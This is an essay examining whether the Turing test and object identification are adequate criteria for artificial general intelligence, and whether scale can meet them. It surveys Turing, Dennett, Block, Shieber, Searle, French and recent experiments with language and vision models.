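# The Turing test and object identification as criteria for artificial general intelligence, and whether scale can meet them

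## What the two tests ask of a machine

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means a machine with roughly the breadth and depth of ability of a human mind. Definitions differ over how broad and how deep, but they all contrast it with programs that do one thing well, such as playing chess. Generality cannot be observed directly, so people have looked for some performance that would be a sign of it. Two of the proposed tests use abilities that almost everyone exercises daily. The Turing test requires a machine to hold a typed conversation that a judge cannot tell from a person's. Object identification requires it to look at whatever is in view and say what it is; the roboticist Rodney Brooks, for example, has named the object recognition of a two-year-old child as a goal for the field. Both tests have easy and hard versions, and much of the argument over them depends on which version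 someone has in mind.

### The imitation game

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, the mathematician Alan Turing (1950) replaced the question of whether machines can think with a game. He thought that answering the original question by the ordinary meanings of "machine" and "think" would amount to taking an opinion poll.

A man, a woman and an interrogator play Turing's imitation game. The interrogator sits in another room, knows the other two only as X and Y, and questions them to decide which is the man and which is the woman. The man tries to mislead the interrogator, and may describe a woman's haircut when asked about his hair. The woman tries to help, probably by telling the truth. Adding "I am the woman, don't listen to him!" does her little good, because the man can type the same thing. A machine then takes the man's part. Turing replaces the question "Can machines think?" with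 whether the interrogator will now be wrong as often as when a man and a woman play.

Under that wording, a machine passes if it fools the interrogator at least as often as a man does. A machine that succeeds in 30 games out of 100 passes if men also succeed in 30, but not if they succeed in 45. Later in the paper, Turing restated the question with a man in the woman's seat. The version researchers usually run today ignores sex and has a judge decide which of two players is the human and which is the machine.

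All the answers arrive as text, ideally by teleprinter, so that the interrogator can't judge by voice. Turing wanted a sharp line between a person's physical and intellectual capacities, and he saw no point in giving a thinking machine artificial flesh. The interrogator can still ask about almost any subject. In Turing's examples, the interrogator asks for a sonnet on the Forth Bridge (the witness declines), a chess move and the sum of 34957 and 70764. The witness takes about 30 seconds to answer 105621, which is 100 too low. Turing doesn't comment on the error, but a mistake like this suits a machine that has to seem human.

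Turing also considered the objection that the game is unfair to machines. A man pretending to be a computer would be given away at once by his slow and inaccurate arithmetic, and a machine might likewise do something that deserves to be called thinking but still imitate people poorly. Turing called this objection very strong, but answered that it need not trouble anyone if a machine does play well. So on his account, only success in the game is evidence about whether a machine thinks, because a machine that loses may still think.

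The figures of five minutes and 70 per cent, often quoted as rules of the test, come from a separate forecast. Turing expected that in about fifty years, around 2000, computers with a storage capacity of about 10^9 binary digits (about 125 megabytes) would play well enough that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of making the right identification after five minutes. Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues (2026), in *Who are you?*, point out that the 70 per cent figure belongs to this prediction and not to the criterion. A machine could therefore fulfil the forecast even if judges identified it correctly in 70 games out of 100.

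### Two-party, three-party and long tests

Turing did not specify how long the game should last or how skilled the judges should be, and later experimenters have made different choices. The simplest form is the two-party test, in which a judge talks to a single partner and says whether it is a human or a machine. Turing noted that examiners already use the game without its second player, calling it a viva voce, to find out whether a student understands a subject or has learnt it by rote.

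A two-party test has no obvious pass mark. The standard could be that judges call the machine human at least half the time, or that they do so as often as they call real people human. These standards can give different results, since judges who expect machines will reject some of the people too. In one two-party study that Wellyanto and colleagues cite, judges accepted the human partners as human only 66 per cent of the time, so a machine judged human 55 per cent of the time would meet the first standard but not the second.

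The three-party test, in which the judge questions a human and a machine side by side, removes much of this difficulty. The cognitive scientists Jones and Bergen (2026), in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, give reasons to expect it to be harder for the machine. The judge can compare it with a real person instead of with a mental picture of how people talk. The judge also knows that exactly one of the two is human, and so cannot err by waving everybody through. Their measure is the win rate, the share of games in which the judge picks the machine as the human. Pure guessing gives 50 per cent, and a machine passes if its win rate is not significantly below that. (A win rate far above 50 per cent is an odder result than it looks, because it means that judges can tell the two apart but have them the wrong way round.)

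A pass of this sort means that the experiment found no difference, which can also happen because the experiment is small or its judges are careless. To guard against careless judges, Jones and Bergen also had them face ELIZA, a rule-based chatbot from the 1960s. If judges cannot pick out the human beside ELIZA, their verdicts on a better program mean little. *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026), a test in Finnish, illustrates the problem of small size. It let judges answer "undecided" and scored them by an identification ratio, which equals correct verdicts minus incorrect ones, divided by all verdicts. The study tested whether this ratio differed from zero, the score expected by chance, over 36 games. With so few games, it would have only about an even chance of detecting a difference even if judges were really right two times in three.

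Longer tests are harder to pass, because a pretence is easier to keep up for five minutes than for two hours. *A Wager on the Turing Test* (2002) gives the rules of a bet between the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who holds that a computer will pass by 2029, and the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor, who holds that none will. Three judges each interview one computer and three humans for two hours apiece, 24 hours of interviews in all. The computer has to convince at least two of the three judges that it is human. The judges also rank all four candidates from least to most human, and the computer's median rank must equal or beat that of at least two of the three people. The ranking rule excludes a computer that convinces two judges but ranks as the least human of the four candidates.

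A public forecasting question, Metaculus' *When will an AI first pass a long, informed, adversarial Turing test?* (2022), includes similar requirements in its title. A long test lasts at least two hours. In an informed test, the judges and human players know how current AI systems tend to fail, and in an adversarial test, they all try in earnest to expose the machine. The usual pass mark for such a test is more lenient than these conditions, requiring at least half of the judges to rate the machine more human than at least a fifth of the human players.

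Other variants change what the machine has to imitate. In the Personal Imitation Game of Wellyanto and colleagues, the machine must pass for a particular person before a judge who knows that person. The philosopher and computer scientist William Rapaport (2026), in *Has AI Succeeded?*, concludes that there is no single Turing test, only a family of Turing-like tests, and that we should ask whether a system passes many of them, before many judges. He borrows Daniel Dennett's contrast between friendly conversation and aggressive probing. An ordinary user who chats with a machine and notices nothing wrong has tested it in a sense, but not in the same way as an expert who knows where such systems fail.

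### From a list of labels to "what is this?"

No single paper defines object identification as a test the way Turing's paper defined his, and its versions differ at least as much as those of the Turing test. For example, one photograph might show a teapot side on, standing on a table with its spout and handle visible. Another might show it tipped over with its base to the camera, so that little is visible except a pale disc with a rim.

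The least demanding level is closed-set recognition, in which the machine chooses from a fixed list. The standard list has 1,000 labels and comes from ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs. A classifier trained on it scores every label and answers with the highest-scoring one. "Teapot" is on the list, and in the ordinary photograph only a few of the other 999 labels, such as "coffeepot", are likely to score close to it. The tipped pot is harder because the parts that distinguish a teapot from a bowl or a plate are out of sight. Even then, the list makes the task easier by ruling out everything it omits.

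A shorter list of labels makes the task easier. *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers* (Kisel, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) examines a multiple-choice format in which the model chooses between the right label and three wrong ones. Accuracy was 10 to 15 per cent lower when the wrong labels were ones that another classifier tends to confuse with the right one than when they were drawn at random.

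At the next level, the user gives the machine its labels as words during the test. *Multi-Modal Classifiers for Open-Vocabulary Object Detection* (2023) distinguishes closed-vocabulary systems, which learn their categories during training, from open-vocabulary systems, which take whatever categories the user wants at the time of use. An open-vocabulary system typically converts the picture and each label into strings of numbers and picks the label whose numbers are closest to the picture's. The user can offer "teapot", "kettle", "watering can" and "samovar" even if the machine had no set of training pictures labelled with any of those words. To identify the tipped pot, the machine has to match the word to a view that few captioned photographs are likely to show.

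The top level is open-ended object identification, in which the machine gets no list of possible answers. A small change in wording can separate this from choosing off a list. In *What Do You See?* (2024), one instruction gives a model the class labels and asks it to choose, while another asks only what it sees and for a precise description of any object, including its type. To answer the open question, a machine must decide which object in the picture matters and whether to call it crockery, a teapot or a particular make of teapot. If the pot is lying with its base toward the viewer, the question gives no clue that it might be a teapot. The everyday ability to identify objects also covers unfamiliar kinds, for which "some sort of pot, I'm not sure" may be the best answer available.

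Scores do not always drop at each rung. Kisel and colleagues gave models the same ImageNet pictures with and without the full list of 1,000 labels, and half of the models did better without it. Qwen3-VL, an open model from China, scored about 69 per cent when it answered freely and 64 per cent when it had to choose from the list. OpenAI's GPT-4o did better with the list, scoring about 75 per cent compared with 71 per cent without it. Part of the reason some models did worse with the list is that they sometimes replied with a name that was not on it, which counted as an error. When the researchers matched those replies to the nearest listed label, Qwen3-VL's score rose to 67 per cent, still below its score for free answers.

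But they marked the free answers in the same way, by matching each to the nearest of ImageNet's 1,000 labels. A model could get no credit for naming something that had no label, so the result does not show that open-ended identification is as easy as choosing from a list.

Object identification is hard to score at any level, because a photograph often has more than one right answer. Kisel and colleagues relabelled 31,250 ImageNet pictures and found that about 38 per cent showed objects from several of the listed classes and about 4 per cent showed objects from none. One picture was officially labelled "sunglasses". The new annotators listed a T-shirt, sunglasses and a bubble, and several models answered "scuba diver".

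### Scale and scaling laws

Much of the hope that machines will meet either criterion rests on scale. The word covers the size of a model (its parameters, the adjustable numbers that training fixes), the amount of training data and the computation spent on training. A scaling law is a formula that researchers fit to the errors of models they have already trained, in order to predict the error of a larger one. A common form is

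error = E + A / N^α

where N is some measure of scale, E is a floor that no amount of scale removes, and A and α are constants from the fit. The term A / N^α is the reducible loss, the part of the error that more scale could in principle take away. It shrinks slowly when α is small. With an α of 0.1, chosen here only for illustration, a tenfold increase in scale removes about a fifth of the reducible loss, and halving it takes roughly a thousandfold increase.

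A language model is a program trained on large amounts of text, and its error is usually measured by how well it predicts the next word. Neither the Turing test nor object identification measures this. It takes a further argument to show that a model with lower prediction error will fool a judge or name an object correctly, and people disagree about how good that argument is.

### Passing, meaning and scale

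The dispute involves three questions that must be answered separately: whether a machine passes, whether passing shows general intelligence, and whether more scale would enable a machine to pass.

Whether a machine passes is an empirical question once somebody has fixed the test's form and pass mark. Rapaport treats whether the machine is intelligent as a separate question, and notes that some people accept that language models have passed but deny that the models think.

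Whether passing shows general intelligence depends on what the ability requires, and more games alone cannot settle that. Supporters of the Turing test usually consider it sufficient, because they think a machine that can converse like a person about anything has shown enough. Object identification is more often treated as necessary. If both claims are right, failing the imitation game is weak evidence against general intelligence, as Turing himself allowed, while failing to recognise a teapot from below is strong evidence against it. Identifying objects would still not be enough to show general intelligence.

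Someone can accept the forecast that more scale would produce a pass and still think the test worthless. Turing restated his question as whether a computer could play the game given adequate storage, more speed and "an appropriate programme". Storage and speed have grown far beyond his figures. People still disagree about how much of the programme comes from training a larger model on more data and how much somebody has to supply by other means.

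## The view that open conversation is a sufficient test of general intelligence

People who consider the Turing test sufficient usually think a judge can use conversation to test almost all other abilities. Turing held that questions and answers suited nearly any field of human endeavour one might want to include. A judge who wants to know whether a machine understands jealousy, for example, can describe a marriage and ask what is likely to go wrong. A typed conversation can't test physical skills such as swimming and carpentry, although the judge can still ask about them, for instance how to stop a plank from splitting.

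Descartes had much the same thought in the seventeenth century. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test* recounts that he denied a machine could arrange words to reply meaningfully to whatever anybody said to it. He also doubted that a machine could have enough different organs to act in every situation in life as reason makes people act, and he concluded that machines do not think. Someone who agrees with him that such conversation requires thought, but is less sure that no machine will manage it, arrives at something close to the Turing test.

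### Dennett's unrestricted test

In his 1985 essay *Can Machines Think?*, Daniel Dennett (2004) argued that the Turing test is strong enough as long as the judge may ask anything. He assumed that nothing could win the imitation game without being able to do indefinitely many other clearly intelligent things. He offered this as an empirical claim, not a definition of thinking.

He explained the idea with a test for great cities. A city passes if, on a randomly chosen day, a visitor can hear a symphony orchestra, see a Rembrandt, watch a professional sports match, and eat a particular French dish of pike dumplings for lunch. A visitor can check all four in a day, and a city that offers them will ordinarily offer much else, though nobody believes that they alone make a city great.

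Dennett saw that a small town could cheat on the test by hiring a few basketball players, some musicians and a dumpling cook, and renting a cheap Rembrandt. This works only if the town knows the list of requirements beforehand. A judge in an unrestricted conversation has no published list, so a machine's builders can't prepare for a few known items and neglect the rest.

One of Dennett's sample questions, which he took from the computer scientist Terry Winograd, shows how much knowledge a short sentence can require. If a committee denies a group a parade permit "because they advocated violence", "they" refers to the group. If the committee denies the permit "because they feared violence", "they" refers to the committee. The grammar is the same in both cases, so to interpret both correctly, a reader has to know that parades need permission, that the people who grant it worry about disorder,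 and that advocating violence makes them less likely to grant it.

A machine could memorise this pair, which has been in print for decades, so a careful judge would invent another, such as "The neighbours complained about the drummers because they practised at midnight" and "The neighbours complained about the drummers because they had exams in the morning." The judge could then ask what compromise the neighbours might accept. A program that only takes questions about moon rocks is never asked such things, and could do very well with a database and some grammar.

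*Turing's Brainchild*, an introduction to Turing's paper, compares the test to the net on a basketball hoop, which replaces a delicate judgment about whether the ball went through with an indisputable result. The test can likewise settle whether a machine passed, but inferring general intelligence from a pass still depends on Dennett's assumption that anything able to pass would have many other intelligent abilities. This is a safe assumption about people, because somebody who can discuss anything can usually also plan a journey or learn a card game. It needs separate evidence for machines, because a program might learn to converse without gaining some of those other abilities.

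### An argument from current models

In a *Nature* comment titled *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) argue that machines with general intelligence already exist. According to Erika Johnson's account for the University of California, they define general intelligence by breadth and depth. Breadth means having abilities in several domains, such as mathematics, language, science, practical reasoning and creative work, and depth means performing strongly in those domains rather than engaging with them superficially.

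Much of their case is that a general intelligence need not be perfect, master every subject, work the way a human brain does or surpass human beings. No individual person is perfect or masters every subject, so anyone who required this of a machine would also have to deny that people have general intelligence. Chen concludes that insofar as individual humans have general intelligence, current language models have it too.

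Chen and colleagues sort the evidence into three levels. The first, the Turing-test level, requires basic literacy and adequate conversation. Other researchers at their university reported that judges took GPT-4.5 for the human 73 per cent of the time. The second, the expert level, requires gold-medal results in olympiads, doctoral-level problem solving in several fields, and competent creative and practical reasoning. The third, the superhuman level, requires revolutionary scientific discoveries. They hold that the best models have reached the first two levels, and that few humans ever reach the third.

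So they do not rely on conversation alone, since they would hardly need the second level if the first were sufficient. But they infer intelligence from performance at every level, as we do with people, and their method is the same as Turing's in that respect.

They also answer objections by comparing models with people. They respond to the complaint that models confidently state falsehoods by pointing out that people have false memories and biases and are still intelligent. This shows that error is compatible with intelligence, but not that models and people err in similar ways or equally often. They respond to the complaint that models have no bodies with the example of the physicist Stephen Hawking, who communicated almost entirely through text and synthesised speech. His case is good evidence that an intelligent being need not move about, but weaker evidence that one can become intelligent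 without a body, because he grew up with a working one.

Another objection is that language models are "stochastic parrots", which recombine patterns from their training data and must therefore fail on truly new problems. Expert-level results count against this prediction to the extent that the problems were new. Olympiad problems are better evidence here than old textbook exercises because organisers write new ones every year.

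*Turing cycles* (2026), a reply to the comment by Chen and colleagues, objects that they slip from talking about general intelligence to using the term AGI. The two terms can differ in meaning. An ordinary adult has general intelligence as Chen and colleagues define it, whereas some people reserve "AGI" for a machine that could do most paid work. Johnson reports that Chen and colleagues reject such commercial standards because speed and profitability may result from intelligence but are not part of it. Their claim is therefore more modest than it would seem to a reader who understands AGI in the commercial sense.

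### Block's stored conversations

All of this evidence concerns what machines do, and there is a well-known argument that no amount of such evidence could be enough. In his 1981 paper *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, Ned Block described a machine that would pass the Turing test yet have "the intelligence of a toaster". Block was developing an idea that Claude Shannon and John McCarthy had sketched in 1956.

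Block began by making the test harder to attack. ELIZA, a program that only picks out key words and returns stock phrases, had impressed people so much that its inventor's secretary asked him to leave the room while she talked to it. Block thought it would be silly for a machine's intelligence to depend on how gullible its judges are, so he dropped the judge and granted that somebody could define a sensible reply. The view he then attacked was that intelligence is the capacity to produce sensible replies to any sequence of remarks. By "intelligence" he meant having thought or reason at all, not being cleverer than somebody else.

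The number of strings of sentences that a person could type in an hour is very large but finite. A huge team of programmers could in principle go through them and keep each string that reads as a conversation in which one party replies sensibly throughout, perhaps as Block's Aunt Bertha would. A machine would store these strings. When the judge typed a sentence, the machine would pick at random a string that begins with it and type that string's second sentence. When the judge answered, the machine would pick a string that begins with those three sentences and type its fourth, and so on until the hour was up.

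Block's machine always gives a sensible reply by searching a list. If it makes a good pun, one of the programmers thought of the pun. Block compares it with a man who looks like a genius at chess until people learn that he is playing two grandmasters at once and relaying each one's moves to the other. Block concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on the internal process that produces it, a doctrine he calls psychologism. He does not require a machine to work like a human brain. He allows that Martians who processed information quite differently from us could be intelligent, and he rules out only some ways of producing behaviour, including searching a list.

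Block's argument also applies to tests other than conversation. He points out that a creature with camera-like eyes can receive only finitely many different pictures in a given time. A large enough list could therefore pair every series of pictures with a suitable action, or every photograph with the name of the object in it. The same could be done for expert examinations. If Block is right, no test of behaviour is sufficient by definition, and conversation is no weaker in this respect than the other tests.

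### How long the list would have to be

The obvious objection is that nobody could build the machine. English text is fairly predictable, and each further character adds only about one bit of information, as much as the toss of a coin. A message of *n* characters can therefore take roughly 2^n likely forms. If the judge types 400 characters in all, or about 80 words, the number is

2^400 = 10^(400 × 0.301) ≈ 10^120

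and the machine needs a stored reply for each. Stuart Shieber (2006), in *Does the Turing Test Demonstrate Intelligence or Not?*, puts the information capacity of the universe at no more than about 10^120 bits, using the age of the universe and a principle from physics that limits how much information a region can hold. Even if each reply took up a single bit, the list would fill the universe after about 24 seconds of talk from the judge. (Pictures are no easier. A black-and-white image of 20 by 20 dots also has 2^400 variants.)

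To be safe, Shieber then allowed for 10^200 bits in the universe, 80 orders of magnitude more. Because each added character doubles the list, the judge needs only about 670 characters instead of 400, and the conversation still lasts less than a minute.

Shieber's later calculations, in *There Can Be No Turing-Test–Passing Memorizing Machines* (2014), also account for the speed of light. A machine the size of the universe would take billions of years to fetch an entry from the far side. The highest storage density he considers is one bit per Planck volume, a cube about 10^-35 metres across.

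| What the machine may use | Longest test it could pass |
|---|---|
| The whole universe at one bit per Planck volume, ignoring the speed of light | 37 seconds |
| The same density, with signals no faster than light | 27 seconds |
| The same density, in a machine the size of the Earth | 25 seconds |
| A machine one mile in radius, with a trillion bits per cubic centimetre | 5.6 seconds |

In a 2015 blog post, *in support of behavioral tests of intelligence*, Shieber summarizes the limit as "no more than a few seconds", which fits the last row best. The difference hardly matters for a five-minute test.

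Drew McDermott (2013) got far larger numbers in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*. He let the judge type up to 500 characters at a time, mostly words from a 10,000-word dictionary, and estimated about 10^367 possible inputs for a single turn, compared with about 10^185 Planck volumes in the observable universe. For an hour with 50 exchanges, he gives about 10^17,500, although multiplying his figures out gives 10^18,350. His totals are larger partly because he includes strings of words that make no sense, while Shieber's one bit per character covers roughly what people are likely to write.

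A machine that passes must therefore generalise. Suppose it has 10^120 stored replies and the judge types 670 characters. The stored replies cover fewer than one in 10^80 of the messages the judge could have sent. If the machine still answers sensibly half the time, it cannot have stored more than a tiny fraction of those answers, so it must work out the rest from something much shorter than a list of them. McDermott gives the example of a judge who says that his name is Pradeep and that he will ask about it later. A pure list needs a separate set of conversations for every possible name, while a program that keeps the name in a storage slot needs only one set. Similarly, the school method of carrying digits replaces a list of 810,000 entries giving the sum of every pair of three-digit numbers.

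A single good conversation could still be luck. Shieber's *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof* (2007) addresses this with a method borrowed from computer science, in which a questioner checks a claim by asking random questions and accepts a small chance of error. If a machine can respond sensibly to fewer than half of all possible lines of questioning, its chance of handling more than three quarters of 1,000 randomly chosen ones is below one in 10^27, by the formula in Shieber's 2006 paper.

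The word "randomly" matters because real judges tend to say hello and ask about the weekend, and prepared answers to such openings could last much longer than 27 seconds. The calculation protects the test only if judges ask questions nobody could have foreseen, which is another reason to insist, as Dennett did, that they may ask anything.

### What Block can still say

Block knew that his machine was too big to build. He roughly estimated that it would need 10^1500 strings, from 100 sentences with 10^15 meaningful possibilities each. He replied that the machine need only be logically possible, because he was attacking a claim about what intelligence is. If somebody defines intelligence as the capacity to reply sensibly, one imaginable counterexample refutes the definition, even if nobody could build it. The philosopher Alexander Pruss (2024) likewise says that his own version, which stores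 every answer a woman called Alice would give, would need a memory larger than the universe, but that this does not affect the argument.

Shieber agrees that passing doesn't logically guarantee intelligence, and claims only that it is overwhelming evidence of intelligence in a universe like ours. Turing may have wanted no more than that. *A New Interpretation of the Turing Test* finds a reply to the objection based on such machines in his remarks for a 1952 radio broadcast. The reply rests on the practical limits of storage. Someone judging an actual machine can reasonably ignore an explanation that needs more storage than the universe has.

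The same count applies to machines of ordinary size. One terabyte is about 8 × 10^12 bits, or close to 2^43, so a pure list of that size would run out after the judge had typed about 43 characters, or nine words. A one-terabyte language model that holds a sensible, unforeseen conversation for five minutes is therefore not Block's machine, even if it has memorised many passages.

Block's better reply is that generalising is not the same as thinking. Dennett had suggested to him that intelligence is the capacity to respond sensibly without an explosion in the resources required. Block answered that Dennett was already conceding his main point, since this definition makes intelligence depend partly on how the machine works. He also doubted that the capacity was enough for intelligence. He imagined a computer that predicts what a person will type by calculating the path of every particle in that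 person's body. It needs no enormous list, and Block thought it was not thinking either, though he admitted he had not fully argued the case.

He also suggested that a modest store of conversations, combined with tricks like ELIZA's, might do as well as most people, who get bored, misread things and ramble. McDermott rejects this. He argues that no short list of tricks reduces 10^17,500 by much, and that anyone who shrank the list that far would be doing research in artificial intelligence, since "one man's tricks are another man's trade". This seems right about short lists of tricks. But the slot that stores Pradeep's name also generalises a little, and nobody would call it intelligent. The count shows that a machine which passes has many such ways of shortening the list, but not how well they would work outside the conversations in which judges tested it.

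McDermott also questions whether the list would be as unintelligent as it seems, given how it might be filled in. If actors play out every conversation, the list records their thinking. But a computer could also start from a working model of a human mind and convert it automatically into a list, much as programmers replace a slow calculation with answers worked out in advance. McDermott argues that we should then credit the list with whatever mental states we would credit to the model. It is hard to be sure of this, because a printed table of logarithms also comes from a calculation, and we don't say that the book calculates. McDermott says he aims only to show that this argument against the Turing test fails, not to rescue the test.

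### Searle's Chinese room

The philosopher John Searle raised a different objection in 1980. He imagined a person who knows no Chinese sitting in a room with a rule book in English. People outside pass in questions in Chinese. The person follows the rules for matching and rearranging the symbols and hands back answers that a native speaker would accept, without understanding any of it. Searle concluded that a computer running the same program would not understand Chinese either, since it too only follows rules for symbols.

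The counting reply does not apply to this argument, because the rule book can be short and general. Other replies do, such as the suggestion that the person is only one part of the system and the whole system understands. Searle answered that the person could memorise the rules and would still understand nothing. Block, who used a similar example, warned that intuitions about such cases are too easily manipulated to be relied on alone. He thought some systems of this kind would be intelligent.

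Searle's objection has less force when AGI means a certain breadth and depth of ability, because he accepts that the room can answer questions in Chinese but denies that it understands them. A room that could answer any question in Chinese, including new math problems and requests for marriage advice, would have a very broad ability whether or not anything in it understood Chinese.

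## The view that the Turing test measures imitation and not intelligence

Block and Searle imagined machines that passed the test, and denied that this would prove them intelligent. Other critics object to how the test works. Some say that gullible judges make it too easy. Others say that a well-prepared judge could identify anything that had not lived a human life, so the test detects only human-like intelligence. A newer objection is that a machine now has to withhold much of its knowledge to pass. A single test can't be both too easy and nearly impossible, so these critics often have different versions of the test in mind.

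### Gullible judges

In Eisenstein's *A test of artificial intelligence* (2023), the complexity researcher Melanie Mitchell says that "really dumb chatbots" met Turing's criterion decades ago. Eisenstein gives the example of ELIZA, which played a psychotherapist. The role suited a program that understood nothing, because people expect a therapist to answer a remark with a question.

PARRY, a program by the psychiatrist Kenneth Colby, simulated a paranoid patient. Psychiatrists read transcripts of typed conversations with PARRY and with real patients, and picked out the program no better than chance. Here too the role made the program's lapses believable, since a paranoid patient may well ignore a question or change the subject. ELIZA's author, Joseph Weizenbaum, responded with a mock announcement of his own simulated patient, which never replied and, he pointed out, would run on a typewriter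 with no computer attached.

The first Loebner Prize contest tried programs of this kind on ten members of the public at Boston's Computer Museum in November 1991. Shieber, who was a referee, describes the event in *Lessons from a Restricted Turing Test* (1994). Each judge typed with six programs and two people, spending about seven minutes on each. The judge then ranked the eight from least to most human and drew a line between the supposed machines and the supposed people. The organisers knew that no program could pass under open questioning, so they restricted each conversation to one announced topic and forbade "trickery or guile".

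The two people placed above all six programs in the average ranking, but five of the ten judges thought the winning program, by Joseph Weintraub, was human. Of the 60 verdicts on programs, 8 were wrong, or 13 per cent. Three judges took Cynthia Clay, who was talking about Shakespeare, for a machine, at least one of them because no human would know that much about him. Shieber suspects that the rules caused one or two of the errors about programs. The judges knew that at least two partners were human, so a judge who took Clay for a machine had to classify a program as human instead.

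Weintraub's program often repeated the judge's words back. When one judge said they were ready for some fun, it asked why they needed to say so. It also garbled a sentence ending in "aren't you" by swapping the pronouns without fixing the grammar. But Weintraub had entered "whimsical conversation" as his topic, so a judge could take nonsense for wit. In 2014, the organisers of a contest in London announced that a chatbot called Eugene Goostman had passed the Turing test. It played a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy writing in a second language, so judges could similarly excuse its mistakes. The organisers also relied on Turing's forecast about five-minute conversations, which is easier to meet than his criterion.

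Shieber replies that a restricted contest leaves out what made Turing's test demanding. After the 1991 event, he asked Weintraub how he would expose his own program. Weintraub suggested typing gibberish and waiting to see whether the program repeated it later. When Shieber told him that this counted as trickery, Weintraub suggested asking the same question several times, which the rules also forbade. The rules therefore barred the questions most likely to expose the program. Turing's argument depends on a judge who can ask about anything, and a good score under the Loebner rules is weak evidence of how a program would do against such a judge.

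ELIZA did much worse than real people in later experiments. Communications of the ACM's *Beyond Turing* (2024) reports a 2023 experiment in which judges accepted ELIZA as human in 27 per cent of games and real people in 63 per cent. UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans* (2026) reports that ELIZA won about 23 per cent of its games in a three-party test, well below chance. Mitchell's remark about dumb chatbots therefore fits ELIZA only if fooling some people some of the time counts as passing. She seems to have applied a stricter standard in 2024, when she told Communications of the ACM that large language models had not passed the test. She added that people take it too literally, because Turing meant it as a way to think about machine intelligence and not as a well-defined exam.

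Judges also get better with practice. Hayes and Ford (1995), in *Turing Test Considered Harmful*, note that judges could identify many Loebner programs as soon as they resembled ELIZA. But Hayes and Ford also worry that a pass may show only that nobody asked the right question, and practice doesn't rule that out.

### Questions that only a person could answer

Hayes and Ford make the more basic objection that the game rewards deception, and they conclude that passing the test requires "an artificial con artist". A machine playing beside a person has to convince the judge that the person is the machine, so it must constantly attend to the impression it makes. They illustrate this with Turing's original game, in which a man pretends to be a woman. The linguist Robin Lakoff found that American women tended to use more colour words than men, and would say "crimson" or "scarlet" where a man would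 say "red". A man who has read Lakoff can say "crimson" at the right moment, but this shows only that he is good at impersonation. Similarly, one Loebner winner mistyped words on purpose and corrected them at human speed.

Critics also find the test parochial, because a dog has a mind of some sort and would lose every game. They compare artificial intelligence to early attempts at flight, when inventors built machines with feathers and flapping wings. Progress came when people like the Wright brothers stopped copying birds and treated lift, stability and power as separate engineering problems.

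This is a convincing argument against using the Turing test to direct research, and most researchers seem to have accepted it. Pantsar (2025), in *Intelligence is not deception*, observes that reports of programs passing the test have had relatively little effect. CHIA, a research centre at Cambridge, says in *Beyond the Turing Test* (2026) that the field largely abandoned the test as a formal benchmark years ago. It also summarises *The next Turing tests* (2026), an article in *Science* by Hernandez-Orallo, Collins and colleagues, which argues that the test's focus on humanlike intelligence still influences discussions of AGI.

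The objection is weaker against the test as evidence of intelligence. Turing had already said that a machine might think and still lose, so the dog is not a counterexample to his view. A machine would also need a good grasp of what other people know and expect to keep up a deception on any subject against a judge who is trying to expose it. Doing so would suggest intelligence, even if the machine used it to deceive.

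In *Subcognition and the Limits of the Turing Test* (1990), the cognitive scientist Robert French agreed with Turing that a machine that passed the test would be intelligent, but argued that nothing could pass without having experienced the world as people do. He imagined an island where seagulls are the only flying animals. Its philosophers won't certify that a machine can fly unless they can never tell it from a seagull on a radar screen. Jets, helicopters and bats fail this test, and perhaps only gulls from that island would pass.

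French's main evidence is a class of questions he calls subcognitive, because the answers reveal unconscious associations. Before the game, the judge asks ordinary people fifty to a hundred of these questions and averages their answers. The judge then asks both players the same questions and picks as the human the one whose answers are closer to the average.

In some of these questions, players rate how plausible a made-up word is as a name, from 0 (completely implausible) to 10 (completely plausible). Examples are "Flugblogs" as the name of a breakfast cereal, and "Flugly" as the name a child gives a teddy bear or as the surname of a glamorous film star. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the people polled give these three average ratings of 1, 8 and 1. Player X answers 2, 7 and 0, which is off by 1 each time and 3 in total. Player Y has no feeling for the words and answers 4, 5 and 4,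 which is off by 3 each time and 9 in total. The judge picks X as the human. Three answers could mislead, since people differ, but those differences would be hard-pressed to explain a gap that persisted over a hundred questions.

Y can't look the answers up, because the words don't exist. French thinks that "Flugblogs" makes people think of "thug", "ugly" and "blob", which is fatal for a cereal. "Flugly" also suggests "ugly", but for a teddy bear the echoes of "snugly" and "cuddly" win, perhaps with some help from the Ugly Duckling. They do nothing for the film star. (Such associations also go out of date. French wrote before the word "blog" existed, and a poll today might think better of Flugblogs as the name of a computer company, which was another of his questions.)

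Banning made-up words would not solve the problem, because some of French's other questions use ordinary words, such as how good dry leaves are as hiding places or jackets are as blankets. He argues that any question that tests analogy or categorisation draws on the same associations, and that a judge who avoided all such questions would be left with simple factual ones, such as what the capital of France is. The associations also depend on the body. A being exactly like us but with eyes on its knees would experience bicycles, long trousers and crowded hallways differently. A judge who asked enough questions could tell it from a human, even though the position of its eyes seems irrelevant to intelligence.

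In 2001, Peter Turney challenged French's view that only experience could supply these associations. He claimed that a simple program could find humanlike answers by searching 350 million web pages for words that occur together. *Why Co-Occurrence Information Alone Is Not Sufficient to Answer Subcognitive Questions* replied that the program failed on even simple subcognitive questions because it missed how the words were related in context. The paper added that a clever judge could still unmask a program that answered many such questions.

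French had partly changed his mind by the time he wrote *Dusting Off the Turing Test* (2012), which imagines a record of everything that perhaps millions of people had seen, heard, said and read in their lives. Researchers had already recorded 85 per cent of one infant's waking life up to the age of three. French asked whether it was really so far-fetched that a machine could use such data to form associations close enough to a person's to pass the test. As an example, he described pressing your palms together with the two middle fingers folded down, then trying to part each of the other pairs of fingers in turn. A machine without a body can't try this, but French remarked that somebody had probably posted the result online, or soon would.

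Eight months later, French was more pessimistic. In *Moving Beyond the Turing Test* (2012), he predicted that no machine would pass in the foreseeable future, because judges could always find another odd fact about human minds or bodies, and he recommended giving up the attempt. The article also reports that the ring fingers won't part in the finger experiment, so a model trained on the article could have learnt the answer there.

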